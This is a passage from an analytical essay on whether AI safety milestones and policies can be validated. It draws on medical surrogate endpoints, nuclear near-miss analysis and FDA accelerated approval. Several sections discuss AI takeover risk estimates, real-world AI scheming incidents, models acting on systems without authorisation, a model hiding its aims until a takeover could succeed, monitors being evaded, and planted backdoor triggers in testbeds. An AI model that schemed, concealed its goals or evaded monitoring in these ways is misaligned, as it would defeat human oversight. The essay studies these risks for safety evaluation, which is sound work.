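In 1992, the US Congress expected people to copy music at home with digital tape recorders, so it required royalties on sales of digital recording devices. The law's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court decided that the law did not apply because the player copied files from a hard drive. The law became obsolete within six years without manufacturers having to break it.

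A proxy can also work well at first and then become less reliable. In 1991, the US restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government kept raising the limit, to 1,500 million in 1994 and 85,000 million in 2000. By the late 1990s, people could link cheap computers into clusters more powerful than most supercomputers, so the limit no longer kept computing power from anyone. It stayed in force until 2006. Progression-free survival in colorectal cancer similarly became a less reliable proxy as treatments improved.

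Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set this threshold at 10²⁶ operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and computation keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Over time, a fixed threshold will exempt dangerous models and cover harmless ones.

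Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, accept that thresholds are imperfect but consider them necessary. They recommend that governments be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as raise its value. The law article suggests stating a rule's purpose in its text and regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves that purpose. It acknowledges that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality, much as some hospitals did with checklists.

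### Expert estimates

Some people in AI safety estimate the effect of policy directly. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has compared several levels of political commitment. At the low end, which is roughly today's situation, perhaps ten people inside each company try to implement safety measures. At the high end, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development down. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that he put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% at the low end and 7% at the high end, but has since come to expect a smaller reduction.

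Such estimates can help someone make a decision. On the original figures, a campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from the low-commitment case to the strong agreement would lower takeover risk by 0.38 percentage points. If the true gap between the two cases were half as large, the benefit would be 0.19 points. But the figures are judgements about scenarios nobody has observed, used in place of a measured effect. They also describe enforced cooperation between countries. Adopting one national law or voluntary code would move the world only a small, unmeasured part of the way there.

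The essay proposes judging governance work by "minds moved", which would add another surrogate one step before policy adoption. It counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and about three who push for safety even at some personal sacrifice. A funder who relied on the larger number would also need evidence that politicians who discuss the risk later pass effective rules.

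### Adoption as an investment

Defenders of early AI rules can reply that these studies look for results too soon. A first law may do little to reduce harm in its first year, but it can create an agency, train its staff and give it the legal right to demand information. Bommasani and colleagues recommend what they call evidence-generating policy, including public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. If such a policy works, it first produces knowledge that later rules can use. They also argue that early choices shape what is possible afterwards, so waiting for proof has drawbacks.

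The health examples partly support this reply. The Ontario study covered only the third to sixth months after each hospital adopted the checklist, and South Carolina's improvement took three years. A reporting system could itself make validation possible by recording the outcome data that researchers now lack.

But passing a law does not automatically create capacity, and supporters can use the promise of later benefits to excuse almost any disappointing result. Their case would be more convincing if they stated in advance what the law should have built by a certain date. For an incident reporting law, they could check after two years whether the agency has staff who can investigate a report, and whether any company has changed a model because of one. They could also compare the reports with incidents found by journalists and outside researchers. If most of those incidents were never reported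 to the agency, the law has not yet built the capacity its supporters are counting on.

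## Validating milestones when the catastrophe is never observed

A good incident-reporting law would eventually let researchers compare a milestone with counts of injuries and losses. They still couldn't validate it at the trial level against global catastrophes, because that requires counting final outcomes and no such catastrophe has occurred.

### Why the calculation fails

Researchers can estimate the line that links effects on a surrogate to effects on the final outcome, and its R², only if the outcome effects differ between trials. If nobody dies in any group, each hazard ratio is zero divided by zero, and the standard error of its logarithm is infinite. Every slope fits such data equally well, including one that links improvement in the surrogate to more deaths.

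Using differences in risk instead of ratios only hides the problem, because the estimated effect on catastrophe would be exactly zero whether the intervention was excellent or worthless.

Even a catastrophe might not provide a comparison between countries that had adopted safety rules and countries that hadn't. If one careless company's model caused a global disaster, people would die in both.

The absence of a global catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the annual risk is low. Suppose the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are four independent trials, each with the same risk p of a global catastrophe. Setting (1 − p)⁴ equal to 5% gives p = 53%, so the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above 53%.

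A clean record is even weaker evidence that a milestone has reduced the risk. By the method that Kaur applies to test prompts, four clean years are 0.98 times as probable at an annual risk of 1% as at 0.5%. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely would lower their confidence in the higher one from 50% to 49.5%. Halving the odds would take 138 clean years. Kaur also proves that for any fixed number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean record cannot provide a chosen amount of evidence. Four clean years can halve the odds of a given risk relative to half that risk only if the higher figure is at least 27% a year.

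A controlled trial would have to compare many independent worlds. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 4,670 world-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in annual risk from 1% to 0.5%. They would expect about 47 catastrophes in the comparison group and 23 in the other. The whole trial would produce one point on a scatter plot. Passing the stricter test used by the German agency IQWiG takes about 15 points even when the observed correlation is 0.95, so validation would take about 140,000 world-years.

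A catastrophe that kills everyone also leaves nobody to observe it. At an annual risk of 50%, one world in 16 gets through four years, and its inhabitants see the same clean record as people in a safe world. Even the 53% limit may therefore be too low. How far to discount the record is disputed, since survivors can argue that most of them live in the safer worlds.

Because the catastrophe is never observed, researchers who want evidence about a milestone have to count something else and assume that it is related to catastrophe in the right way.

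### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a milder version of this problem. Serious damage to a reactor core is so rare that the NRC can't tell from counting cases whether plants are becoming safer. Since 1979 its analysts have also studied precursors, events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Plants have to report certain failures, and reviewers set aside about 85% of the reports as unimportant. For each of the others, an analyst can mark the failed equipment as failed in a computer model of that plant and calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. For a fault that caused no emergency, such as a pump found to be broken, the analyst instead calculates the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the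 fault lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

In 1978, for example, the Beaver Valley plant lost its outside power supply, and one of its two emergency generators failed. Suppose that core damage would then have required the other generator to fail, with a probability of 5%, and the crew to fail to restore power in time, with a probability of 10%. The conditional probability of core damage would be 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Those two inputs are invented, but the NRC's own estimate was similar, at 0.006. The results for other events vary enormously:

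| Plant and year | What happened | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled the emergency core cooling | 0.4 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | An instrument failure cut off the main water supply and misled the operators | 0.3 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | The lid of the reactor vessel had degraded, and emergency cooling might also have failed | 0.006 |
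| South Texas 1, 2024 | The plant lost outside power, and its backup systems started | 0.000004 |

By this measure, the Browns Ferry fire was as serious as 100,000 events like the one at South Texas, so a simple count of precursors is a poor guide to risk. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports during the year, and analysts identified ten precursors. Over the ten years to 2024, they found 74, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

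The weighted figures can reveal an improvement. Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that analysts went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, from which they estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 they found 58 precursors by the same criteria, but these were less dangerous, and the estimated rate was one-fourteenth of the earlier one. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems and extra protection, at a time when plants were making changes after the Three Mile Island accident. He warns against reading long-term trends into the later reports, because the NRC kept changing its screening rules and models.

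Researchers could use precursor risk as a stand-in for the missing outcome. They could test whether it fell more at plants that adopted a maintenance rule than at plants that did not, and they would have enough variation to tell.

The method depends on nearly complete reporting. Every US nuclear plant has resident government inspectors, and the penalties for hiding an event are severe, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". The method also depends on risk models that analysts can trust to include the main routes to an accident. Even the NRC's analysts could not model some events. Their report for 1990 listed 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that they found impractical to analyse or lacked the information to analyse.

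### Whether AI incidents are precursors

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real incidents of AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intended, because evaluations may produce behaviour that does not occur in real use. They found 698 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and the count rose 4.9-fold over that period. Part of that rise could be due to people using more AI agents or becoming keener to post alarming transcripts. The count also cannot show whether two of the 698 incidents accounted for most of the risk, as two of the 74 nuclear precursors did.

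The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has tried to grade the warning signs of AI loss of control. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines five levels, starting at Level 0 for no observed indicators. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* assigns Level 2 to several incidents in 2026 in which leading models broke through their boundaries and acted on real systems without authorisation. These levels mainly describe where people have seen warning signs. An NRC analyst would also want to know which safeguards were still working during each incident and how often each one fails.

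*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined reports and evaluations of AI systems escaping control and found that none recorded enough to estimate the hazards. It proposes that evaluators log every attempt an agent makes, including those that safeguards block. If an agent used up its allowed steps without escaping, evaluators would treat the run as incomplete rather than as proof that the agent could never escape. Medical researchers do the same with the record of a patient who is still alive when a trial ends.

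Better records would not settle whether these incidents lie on the causal path to catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. If an agent obtains passwords nobody gave it, the incident is a plausible precursor, because a takeover might well require that step. Deleting the wrong folder through carelessness probably isn't on the same path.

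The most worrying path to catastrophe might produce few near misses. A generator fails at the same rate whether or not inspectors count its failures, but a model that intended to seize control, and understood that a failed attempt would expose it, would have reason to behave well until it expected to succeed. Training models until the visible incidents stop could then remove the warning signs without reducing the risk, just as drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats after a heart attack did not reduce deaths.

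The probabilities would also go out of date. If a monitor catches 95% of one model's attempts to evade it, that figure may be useless for the next model. And two monitors built from the same language model may miss the same attempts, so multiplying their failure rates, as in the Beaver Valley example, would make the system look much safer than it is.

Extrapolating from small losses to large ones gives an uncertain estimate of how often catastrophes would happen. Suppose 100 AI incidents a year each cause at least $1 million of damage, and the frequency falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in damage. A trillion-dollar incident would then happen once in 10,000 years. If the frequency fell eightfold at each step instead, it would happen once in about 2,600 years, and if it fell twelvefold, once in about 30,000 years. A few years of data on small incidents could hardly distinguish these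 cases. The method also assumes that a catastrophe is a larger version of an ordinary incident, which is disputed.

### Chains of tested links

Supporters of a milestone can also try to connect it to catastrophe in stages, for example by linking scores to misbehaviour in deployment, misbehaviour to injuries, and injuries to catastrophe.

A chain of surrogates predicts rather weakly even when each link is strong. If three links each have a trial-level correlation of 0.8 and their prediction errors are independent, the correlation between the two ends is 0.8³ = 0.51, and R² falls from 0.64 for one link to 0.26 for the chain.

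If effects are normally distributed around zero, the share of interventions for which two effects have the same sign is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. This gives 80% for a single link and 67% for the chain, compared with 50% for a coin toss. To reach a correlation of 0.85 between the ends, each of the three links would need about 0.95. An adopted policy also has to produce compliance and then a change in conduct, and five links of 0.8 give only 0.33.

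These figures assume that an intervention affects each stage only through the one before. A side effect that skips a stage breaks this assumption, and the correlation between the first and last stages can then be much lower. If two successive links each have a correlation of 0.8, the overall correlation must be at least 0.28. With three such links, it could be anywhere from −0.35 to 1. A negative correlation would mean that interventions that did more for the milestone tended to make catastrophe more likely, even though every tested link looked strong.

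Nobody can test the link from injuries to catastrophe, for the reasons given at the start, but the earlier links are still worth testing. If a score does not predict misbehaviour in deployment, its supporters lose their main argument for claiming that it predicts anything worse.

### The surrogate index

Economists often want to know a programme's effect decades before they can measure it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

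The surrogate index method uses two data sets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and everyone's short-term results. The second is older and covers both short-term results and the final outcome, but need not show who was treated. From the older data, researchers estimate the average final outcome for people with given short-term results and backgrounds. This estimate is the surrogate index. They calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups.

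Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, the percentage of pupils who finish school rises by 0.5 points with each extra point in mathematics and by 0.3 with each extra point in reading. The estimated effect of smaller classes on the percentage who finish school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

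- Unconfoundedness: after adjustment for people's backgrounds, nothing that affects the results also affects who receives the treatment. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: after adjustment for people's backgrounds, the short-term measures together meet Prentice's condition.
- Comparability: people with the same short-term results and backgrounds have the same distribution of final outcomes in both sets of data.

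Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. A misleading advertisement may get many clicks from people who leave immediately, so a company that also measures time spent on its website is less likely to mistake those clicks for future sales. AI developers could similarly combine a refusal score with measures of honesty and of behaviour in long tasks.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job programme for people on welfare in California. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, then followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside and built an index from 13,725 people at three other sites. These are the estimated effects on average employment and earnings over the nine years:

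| Riverside data used | Employment | Earnings per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All nine years | +6.4 points | +$249 |
| First six quarters, assuming the early effect lasts | +11.7 points | +$327 |
| First six quarters, with the index | +6.1 points | +$239 |
| First quarter only, with the index | +1.1 points | +$42 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result. The estimate for employment nearly doubled when the early effect was instead assumed to last.

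The success was partly luck. Athey and colleagues tested the assumptions on data they had set aside. Surrogacy looked reasonable after six quarters, but comparability failed, with employment in Riverside about one percentage point lower than among similar people elsewhere. Without assuming surrogacy, they could say only that the programme's effect on employment lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so the data alone could not show whether the programme helped or harmed. Researchers who lack the final outcomes from their own experiment cannot run these tests.

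The older records contain no global catastrophes. The average outcome is therefore "no catastrophe" at every value of every short-term measure, so the index is always zero and so is the estimated effect of any milestone. The method also requires the older records to cover the range of short-term results in the experiment, but new AI models keep producing results that no earlier model did. A developer could still use an index for nearer-term outcomes, such as predicting a year of misbehaviour in deployment from the first two weeks.

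### Tests on weaker systems

Aerospace engineers test rocket parts in pressure chambers and on vibration rigs before launch. Some AI researchers propose similar testbeds, where they know the true answer and failure does no damage. One team can train a model to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger, and another can try to discover the misbehavior without knowing the trigger. To study whether people could supervise a model that knows more than they do, researchers can train it to be honest on questions a child could check, then see whether it stays honest on questions only a specialist could check.

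Unlike the other substitutes, a testbed allows trial-level validation. Researchers could apply 30 safety methods to models with hidden faults and measure each method's effect on an audit score, then its effect on how often the faults cause harm in a sealed environment. If the two effects were closely related across methods, the score would be a validated surrogate for that kind of harm in that kind of model.

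To apply the result to a more capable model, researchers have to assume comparability again. The flecainide experiments show how much the choice of testbed can matter, because someone who had tested the drug only in dogs with healed heart attacks would probably have thought it safe.

A model whose trainers planted a fault may also be easier to catch than one that has learned to hide its aims. In one benchmark for finding planted triggers, researchers could do well by searching for simple patterns because most of the triggers were simple. Testing with many different faults and several sizes of model would help. It is a clear warning if a method works less well with each increase in size, and modest evidence that it will work on the next larger model if it works equally well at every size tested.

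### Forecasts by experts

Experts can estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without a milestone, but the difference a single grant makes is probably far smaller than the noise in their estimates. Suppose the total risk is around 10% and the grant lowers it by 0.0001 percentage points. If forecasts typically vary by one percentage point, researchers would need about 1.6 billion independent forecasts with the grant and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Forecasters also often read the same papers, so they may share errors that averaging would not remove.

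A betting market would not solve the problem of validating milestones when the catastrophe is never observed. Traders would gain almost nothing by correcting a price that was wrong by one part in a million, and nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet on human extinction.

Forecasts about large changes, such as an enforced international agreement, are less affected by noise, but the question needs careful wording. Suppose half of all possible futures are dangerous, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and half are fairly safe, with a 2% risk. A law passes in 80% of the dangerous futures and 20% of the safe ones, because legislators respond to alarming events, and it cuts the risk by a quarter. The risk is then:

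- given that the law passes: 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 6.3%
- given that it does not: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

A forecaster's accurate answer to "How likely is a catastrophe if the law passes?" would make a useful law look harmful. Funders need to ask how changing only the law would affect the likelihood of a catastrophe.

It is also hard to tell who is good at forecasting catastrophes. Researchers can score forecasters on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as the result of a laboratory trial. Skill at those questions is some evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes, but nobody has measured how strong that evidence is.

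### Whether causal understanding is enough

In the strict medical sense, nobody can ever validate a milestone against global catastrophe. Kaur argues more narrowly that if a harm is too rare for any affordable benchmark to rule out, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Others reply that medicine is the wrong model. Doctors need to count outcomes because they understand the body poorly. An engineer can judge whether a bridge will hold without a sample of collapsed bridges of the same design, because the engineer knows the loads, has tested the steel until it broke, and can calculate what the bridge will carry. On this view, people who understand how an AI system could cause a catastrophe can work out which safeguards would prevent it.

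The history of nuclear safety supports part of this reply. Analysts completed the first full risk study of commercial reactors in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, by breaking accidents down into failures they could estimate separately. But a review committee soon urged the NRC to check such studies against real events, and analysts spent the next two decades correcting their models. They began with one general set of accident sequences for each of the two main reactor types, and by 1994 they were using 75 models of specific plants. Their causal understanding was useful largely because they kept finding mistakes in it from near misses.

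So the disagreement is mostly about how much of the causal chain people can test, which differs between milestones. Suppose a developer shows in surprise drills that it can shut down every copy of its model within ten minutes, while a skilled team tries to stop it. Many accounts of how AI could escape control depend on people failing to shut it down, so the drill is direct evidence about a safeguard. Relying on it still means assuming that the team is as resourceful as a future model would be. A five-point gain on an honesty benchmark is much less direct evidence, because nobody has established which accidents it would prevent or how often.

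Anyone who appeals to engineering can be asked for what an engineer would provide, including the sequence of events the milestone is meant to interrupt, an estimated failure rate for each safeguard, and the near misses that should become rarer if the account is correct. Without these, causal understanding amounts to biological plausibility, which the heart-rhythm drugs in CAST also had. Health agencies rank biological plausibility lowest of the three levels of evidence they use.

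## Relying on a milestone before it is validated

Funders and regulators often have to act on a milestone when their only evidence for it is a causal argument. Drug regulators face a similar choice when patients will die before a survival trial can finish. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug because of its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory study of whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they don't.

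### Why the FDA began to approve drugs early

*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces accelerated approval to the HIV epidemic, when the usual trial requirements kept new drugs from people who were dying. The FDA issued its first rules for the pathway in 1992, and Congress wrote them into law in 1997.

The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guide for drug companies, sets out the conditions for accelerated approval. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and the drug should generally meet a need that existing treatments do not. Its effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". In judging this, the FDA must by law consider how severe and how rare the disease is and whether patients have alternatives. It can therefore accept weaker evidence for a fatal disease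 with no treatment than for one that doctors can already manage.

The law gives no number for "reasonably likely", and the FDA has sometimes interpreted the phrase very loosely. Eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which boys make almost none of the protein dystrophin. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that key FDA staff thought a dystrophin level of at least 10% of normal would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Treated patients in the trials had less than 1%, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016. The company missed its deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

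The FDA has also turned to a surrogate after evidence on the final outcome proved weak. Its advisers voted against ordinary approval for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because there was too little evidence that it helped patients. In 2021, the FDA instead gave it accelerated approval because it cleared amyloid plaques. When Kaltenboeck and colleagues asked companies, insurers and other experts what predicts that a drug will fail its confirmatory study, the answers included a small effect on the surrogate and the use of accelerated approval as a "salvage option".

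### The promise to find out

Once a drug is on sale, its manufacturer has little reason to hurry a study that might end those sales. Patients also become harder to recruit, because they can get the drug from a doctor without risking assignment to the comparison group.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power over these studies. The agency can now:

- require a confirmatory study to be under way before it approves the drug;
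- set conditions for the study, such as enrolment targets and a completion date;
- use a faster procedure to withdraw an approval.

Companies must also report their progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish what they report. The FDA can use the faster procedure if the company does not pursue the study diligently, the study fails to confirm the benefit, other evidence shows the drug is not safe or effective, or the company promotes the drug with false or misleading claims.

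A second draft guidance, the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), sets three conditions for a confirmatory trial to count as under way. The trial must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans must make finishing on time likely, and the first patients must have enrolled. If recruitment is likely to be especially hard after approval, the FDA may require the company to enroll every participant before approval. It allows exceptions for some rare diseases and for trials that depend on a future event, such as an outbreak.

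The new law generally allows the FDA to use these powers but does not require it to, according to an expert named Feldman in KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023). As of May 2026, the FDA had still not finalized its main guide, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

Confirmatory trials that start before approval seem to produce answers sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs that the FDA later converted to regular approval. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it was not. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap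 for withdrawals, 3.8 years against 7.3, but from only 31 cases. Some of the difference may be because companies start trials sooner for their most promising drugs.

Withdrawals have probably become faster too, although companies have contested only three. After proposing withdrawal, the FDA took 11 months to withdraw bevacizumab for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. Under the 2022 law, it took 7 months to withdraw the cancer drug Pepaxto.

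Under the FDA's 2024 guide, companies should also not seek accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial would be infeasible. An AI safety milestone whose only stated purpose is to prevent a global catastrophe would fail this condition, because no study could confirm the benefit.

### What patients gained from early access

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that 178,708 patients in Medicare (the US government's insurance programme for people aged 65 and over) received a drug for one of these uses before the FDA had withdrawn the approval or converted it to regular approval, or before the end of 2020. They then used trial results to model how much longer these patients lived than they would have on standard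 treatment.

Only 45.3% of the patients took a drug for a use in which it improves overall survival. In total, the patients gained about 76,164 years of life, an average of roughly five months each. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for the most common type of lung cancer. About 17% of patients (30,374) took drugs for uses that companies or the FDA later withdrew.

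Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year of life gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because when a drug had no trial with a comparison group, Naci and colleagues assumed that patients would otherwise have had no treatment to pay for. The life-year figures also leave out improvements in how patients felt.

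The gains are concentrated in a few very good drugs, which can make up for many useless ones, so the share of approvals that fail is a poor measure of whether the programme is worthwhile. The same may be true of AI safety grants, but a funder can find out only by measuring the benefits of the successes as well as counting the failures.

### When confirmation is weak or late

The FDA had accepted the benefit as confirmed in all 102 conversions that Tibau and colleagues examined, yet only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a survival gain. Some of the other drugs helped in different ways. Of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life, 14 found an improvement. If none of the 30 withdrawn uses in the same study improved survival, 26% of all the settled cases would have a proven survival gain.

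*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) found the same percentage by a different method. Of 147 cancer drug approvals that relied on a surrogate and were later tested for a survival benefit, 38 showed one. The sample includes both ordinary and accelerated approvals. A trial can miss a real benefit, especially if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug, so these figures don't prove that the other drugs fail to prolong life.

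The numbers are low partly because the FDA often lets companies confirm one surrogate with another. According to Naci and colleagues, this happened in more than half of accelerated approvals. A company might get approval because its drug shrinks tumours, then confirm the benefit by showing that the drug delays progression. This adds evidence, but the drug's effect on survival can remain unknown.

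Many confirmatory studies also run late. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues analyzed 177 such studies for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021 and found that 54% missed their deadlines, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue studies as of January 2026. The median delay was under five months, but seven were more than a year late and one was almost five years late.

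The problem extends to studies that the FDA orders for other reasons. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports a September 2026 KFF Health News analysis that found hundreds of required studies behind schedule. One example is Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 over the objections of some of its experts and required a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath reports that the company had enrolled 21 by late 2025. The FDA has meanwhile linked the drug to dozens of cases of liver damage, one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

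Companies usually finish late studies. RAPS also reports research finding that companies had completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined. But patients keep taking the drug during the delay. Makena was on sale for over a decade before a study showed that it did not prevent premature births, according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Accelerated Approval Pathway*.

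Regulators do not always follow the result of a confirmatory trial, even when it is clear. The main confirmatory trial of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed its primary endpoint. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the FDA converted the treatment to full approval anyway and also let the company sell it to patients who could no longer walk. Several patients then died of liver failure.

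The recent history of Zepzelca, a lung cancer drug, is closer to how the system should work. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA approved the drug in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. The confirmatory trial enrolled 724 people whose cancer had grown after chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. The company announced the result in June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September. The FDA kept a separate approval for using Zepzelca with another drug earlier in treatment, because that approval was based on a different trial.

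It took six years to get the result, and the withdrawal was complete less than four months later. In the trial, severe side effects from treatment were less common on Zepzelca alone than on chemotherapy (35% against 64%), so some patients may still have preferred the drug.

### What waiting would have cost

Imatinib, a drug for a type of leukaemia, is the standard example in arguments for early access. It has extended some patients' lives by decades, and its confirmatory study succeeded within two years of accelerated approval. If the FDA had waited for that study, some patients who are alive today would have died before the drug was approved.

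Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs gave 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. They also report that Merck, which makes pembrolizumab, credits accelerated approval with bringing the drug to patients about three years sooner. Merck has an interest in making this claim, but three years is about the usual time between accelerated and regular approval.

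Early access matters least for the drugs that are easiest to confirm. In the study of 102 conversions, drugs that improved survival took a median of 2.2 years to convert to full approval, and the others took 3.7. Provisional approval therefore lasts longer for drugs without a proven survival benefit, so a long delay should make doctors more doubtful of a drug.

The case for accelerated approval depends on what happens afterward. An insurer or a patient can accept a large chance that a drug is useless if they will find out soon and can then stop paying for it or taking it. They have much less reason to accept that chance if the confirmatory study is late, measures another surrogate, or has no consequences when it fails.

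### Six parts of a provisional milestone

Someone who wants to rely on an AI milestone in the same way would need six things:

| Part | Accelerated approval | AI evaluation score | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named claim | The drug helps patients with this disease | This training cuts help with violent crime in real conversations by a quarter | This law makes companies fix dangerous faults sooner |
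| Evidence that the claim is reasonably likely | Effect on a surrogate, plus a biological rationale | Past changes to the score went with changes in real misbehaviour | Similar laws changed conduct in other industries |
| A confirmatory study under way | Patients have enrolled | The A/B test has begun | Researchers are recording repair times before the law takes effect |
| A deadline | Target completion date | Three months | Two years |
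| A withdrawal rule | The FDA can remove the approval | The developer restores the old version | The law expires unless legislators renew it |
| An independent judge | The FDA | An outside evaluator with access to the counts | An auditor whom neither supporters nor companies pay |

The AI entries are invented examples. Each claim is about a deployment outcome or a change in conduct that researchers could observe, so it would meet the FDA's requirement that a confirmatory study be feasible. Supporters of the milestone may care mainly about catastrophe, but they would have to argue separately that the outcome or change in conduct affects the risk of one.

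Several of these parts already exist in AI governance, though rarely together. Some companies' safety frameworks list the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, which is a fairly specific claim about when a model is too dangerous to release without them. People who announce better benchmark scores or new laws seldom say how much harm should fall, or by when. There is also no agreed standard for how much evidence makes such a claim reasonably likely.

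OpenAI's comparison of predicted and observed misbehaviour comes close to a confirmatory study, since its researchers made forecasts before each release and counted real cases afterwards. But nobody required the comparison, and no release depended on the result. Outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio test models, but they can't order a company to withdraw one. The European Union's AI Act does give regulators the power to have a general-purpose model restricted or recalled.

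Funders have more freedom than regulators because they can write all six parts into a grant agreement. Many already pay in instalments and ask for reports. But AI safety funders have tended to judge governance grants without written scoring criteria, so a grantee may not know what result would end the funding. A report of meetings held and papers published also doesn't show whether the work reduced harm.

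The drug record suggests some details to get right:

- The study should start before the milestone takes effect. Once every company has adopted a rule, there is no comparison group, just as patients stop joining trials of drugs they can already get.
- The outcome should not be another milestone. A higher score on a second benchmark would repeat the mistake of confirming tumour shrinkage with delayed progression.
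- The people who benefit from a good result should not decide whether to finish the study. A funder could pay the researchers separately from the grantee.
- A missed deadline should have a default consequence, such as a pause in payments. Under the FDA's system, the drug stays on sale unless someone acts.

Deadlines for validating AI milestones also have to be much shorter. A drug doesn't change during its confirmatory trial, and conversion to regular approval takes about three years for a typical cancer drug. OpenAI's comparison covered four successive models in about eight months. By the end of a three-year study of a safety score, hardly anyone would still use the model it tested, so the study would have to be quick or test whether a training method works across several models.

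### A grant in two instalments

Suppose a funder is considering a grant to help companies adopt a new safety practice. It would pay in two equal instalments, one for a first group of companies and one for a second group a year later. The funder thinks there are three possibilities, and estimates the net value of each instalment after subtracting its cost:

- the milestone is valid, and adoption reduces harm (probability 0.5, value +10);
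- the milestone is empty, and adoption changes nothing (probability 0.3, value −2);
- the milestone is harmful, perhaps because companies with the practice take more risks (probability 0.2, value −4).

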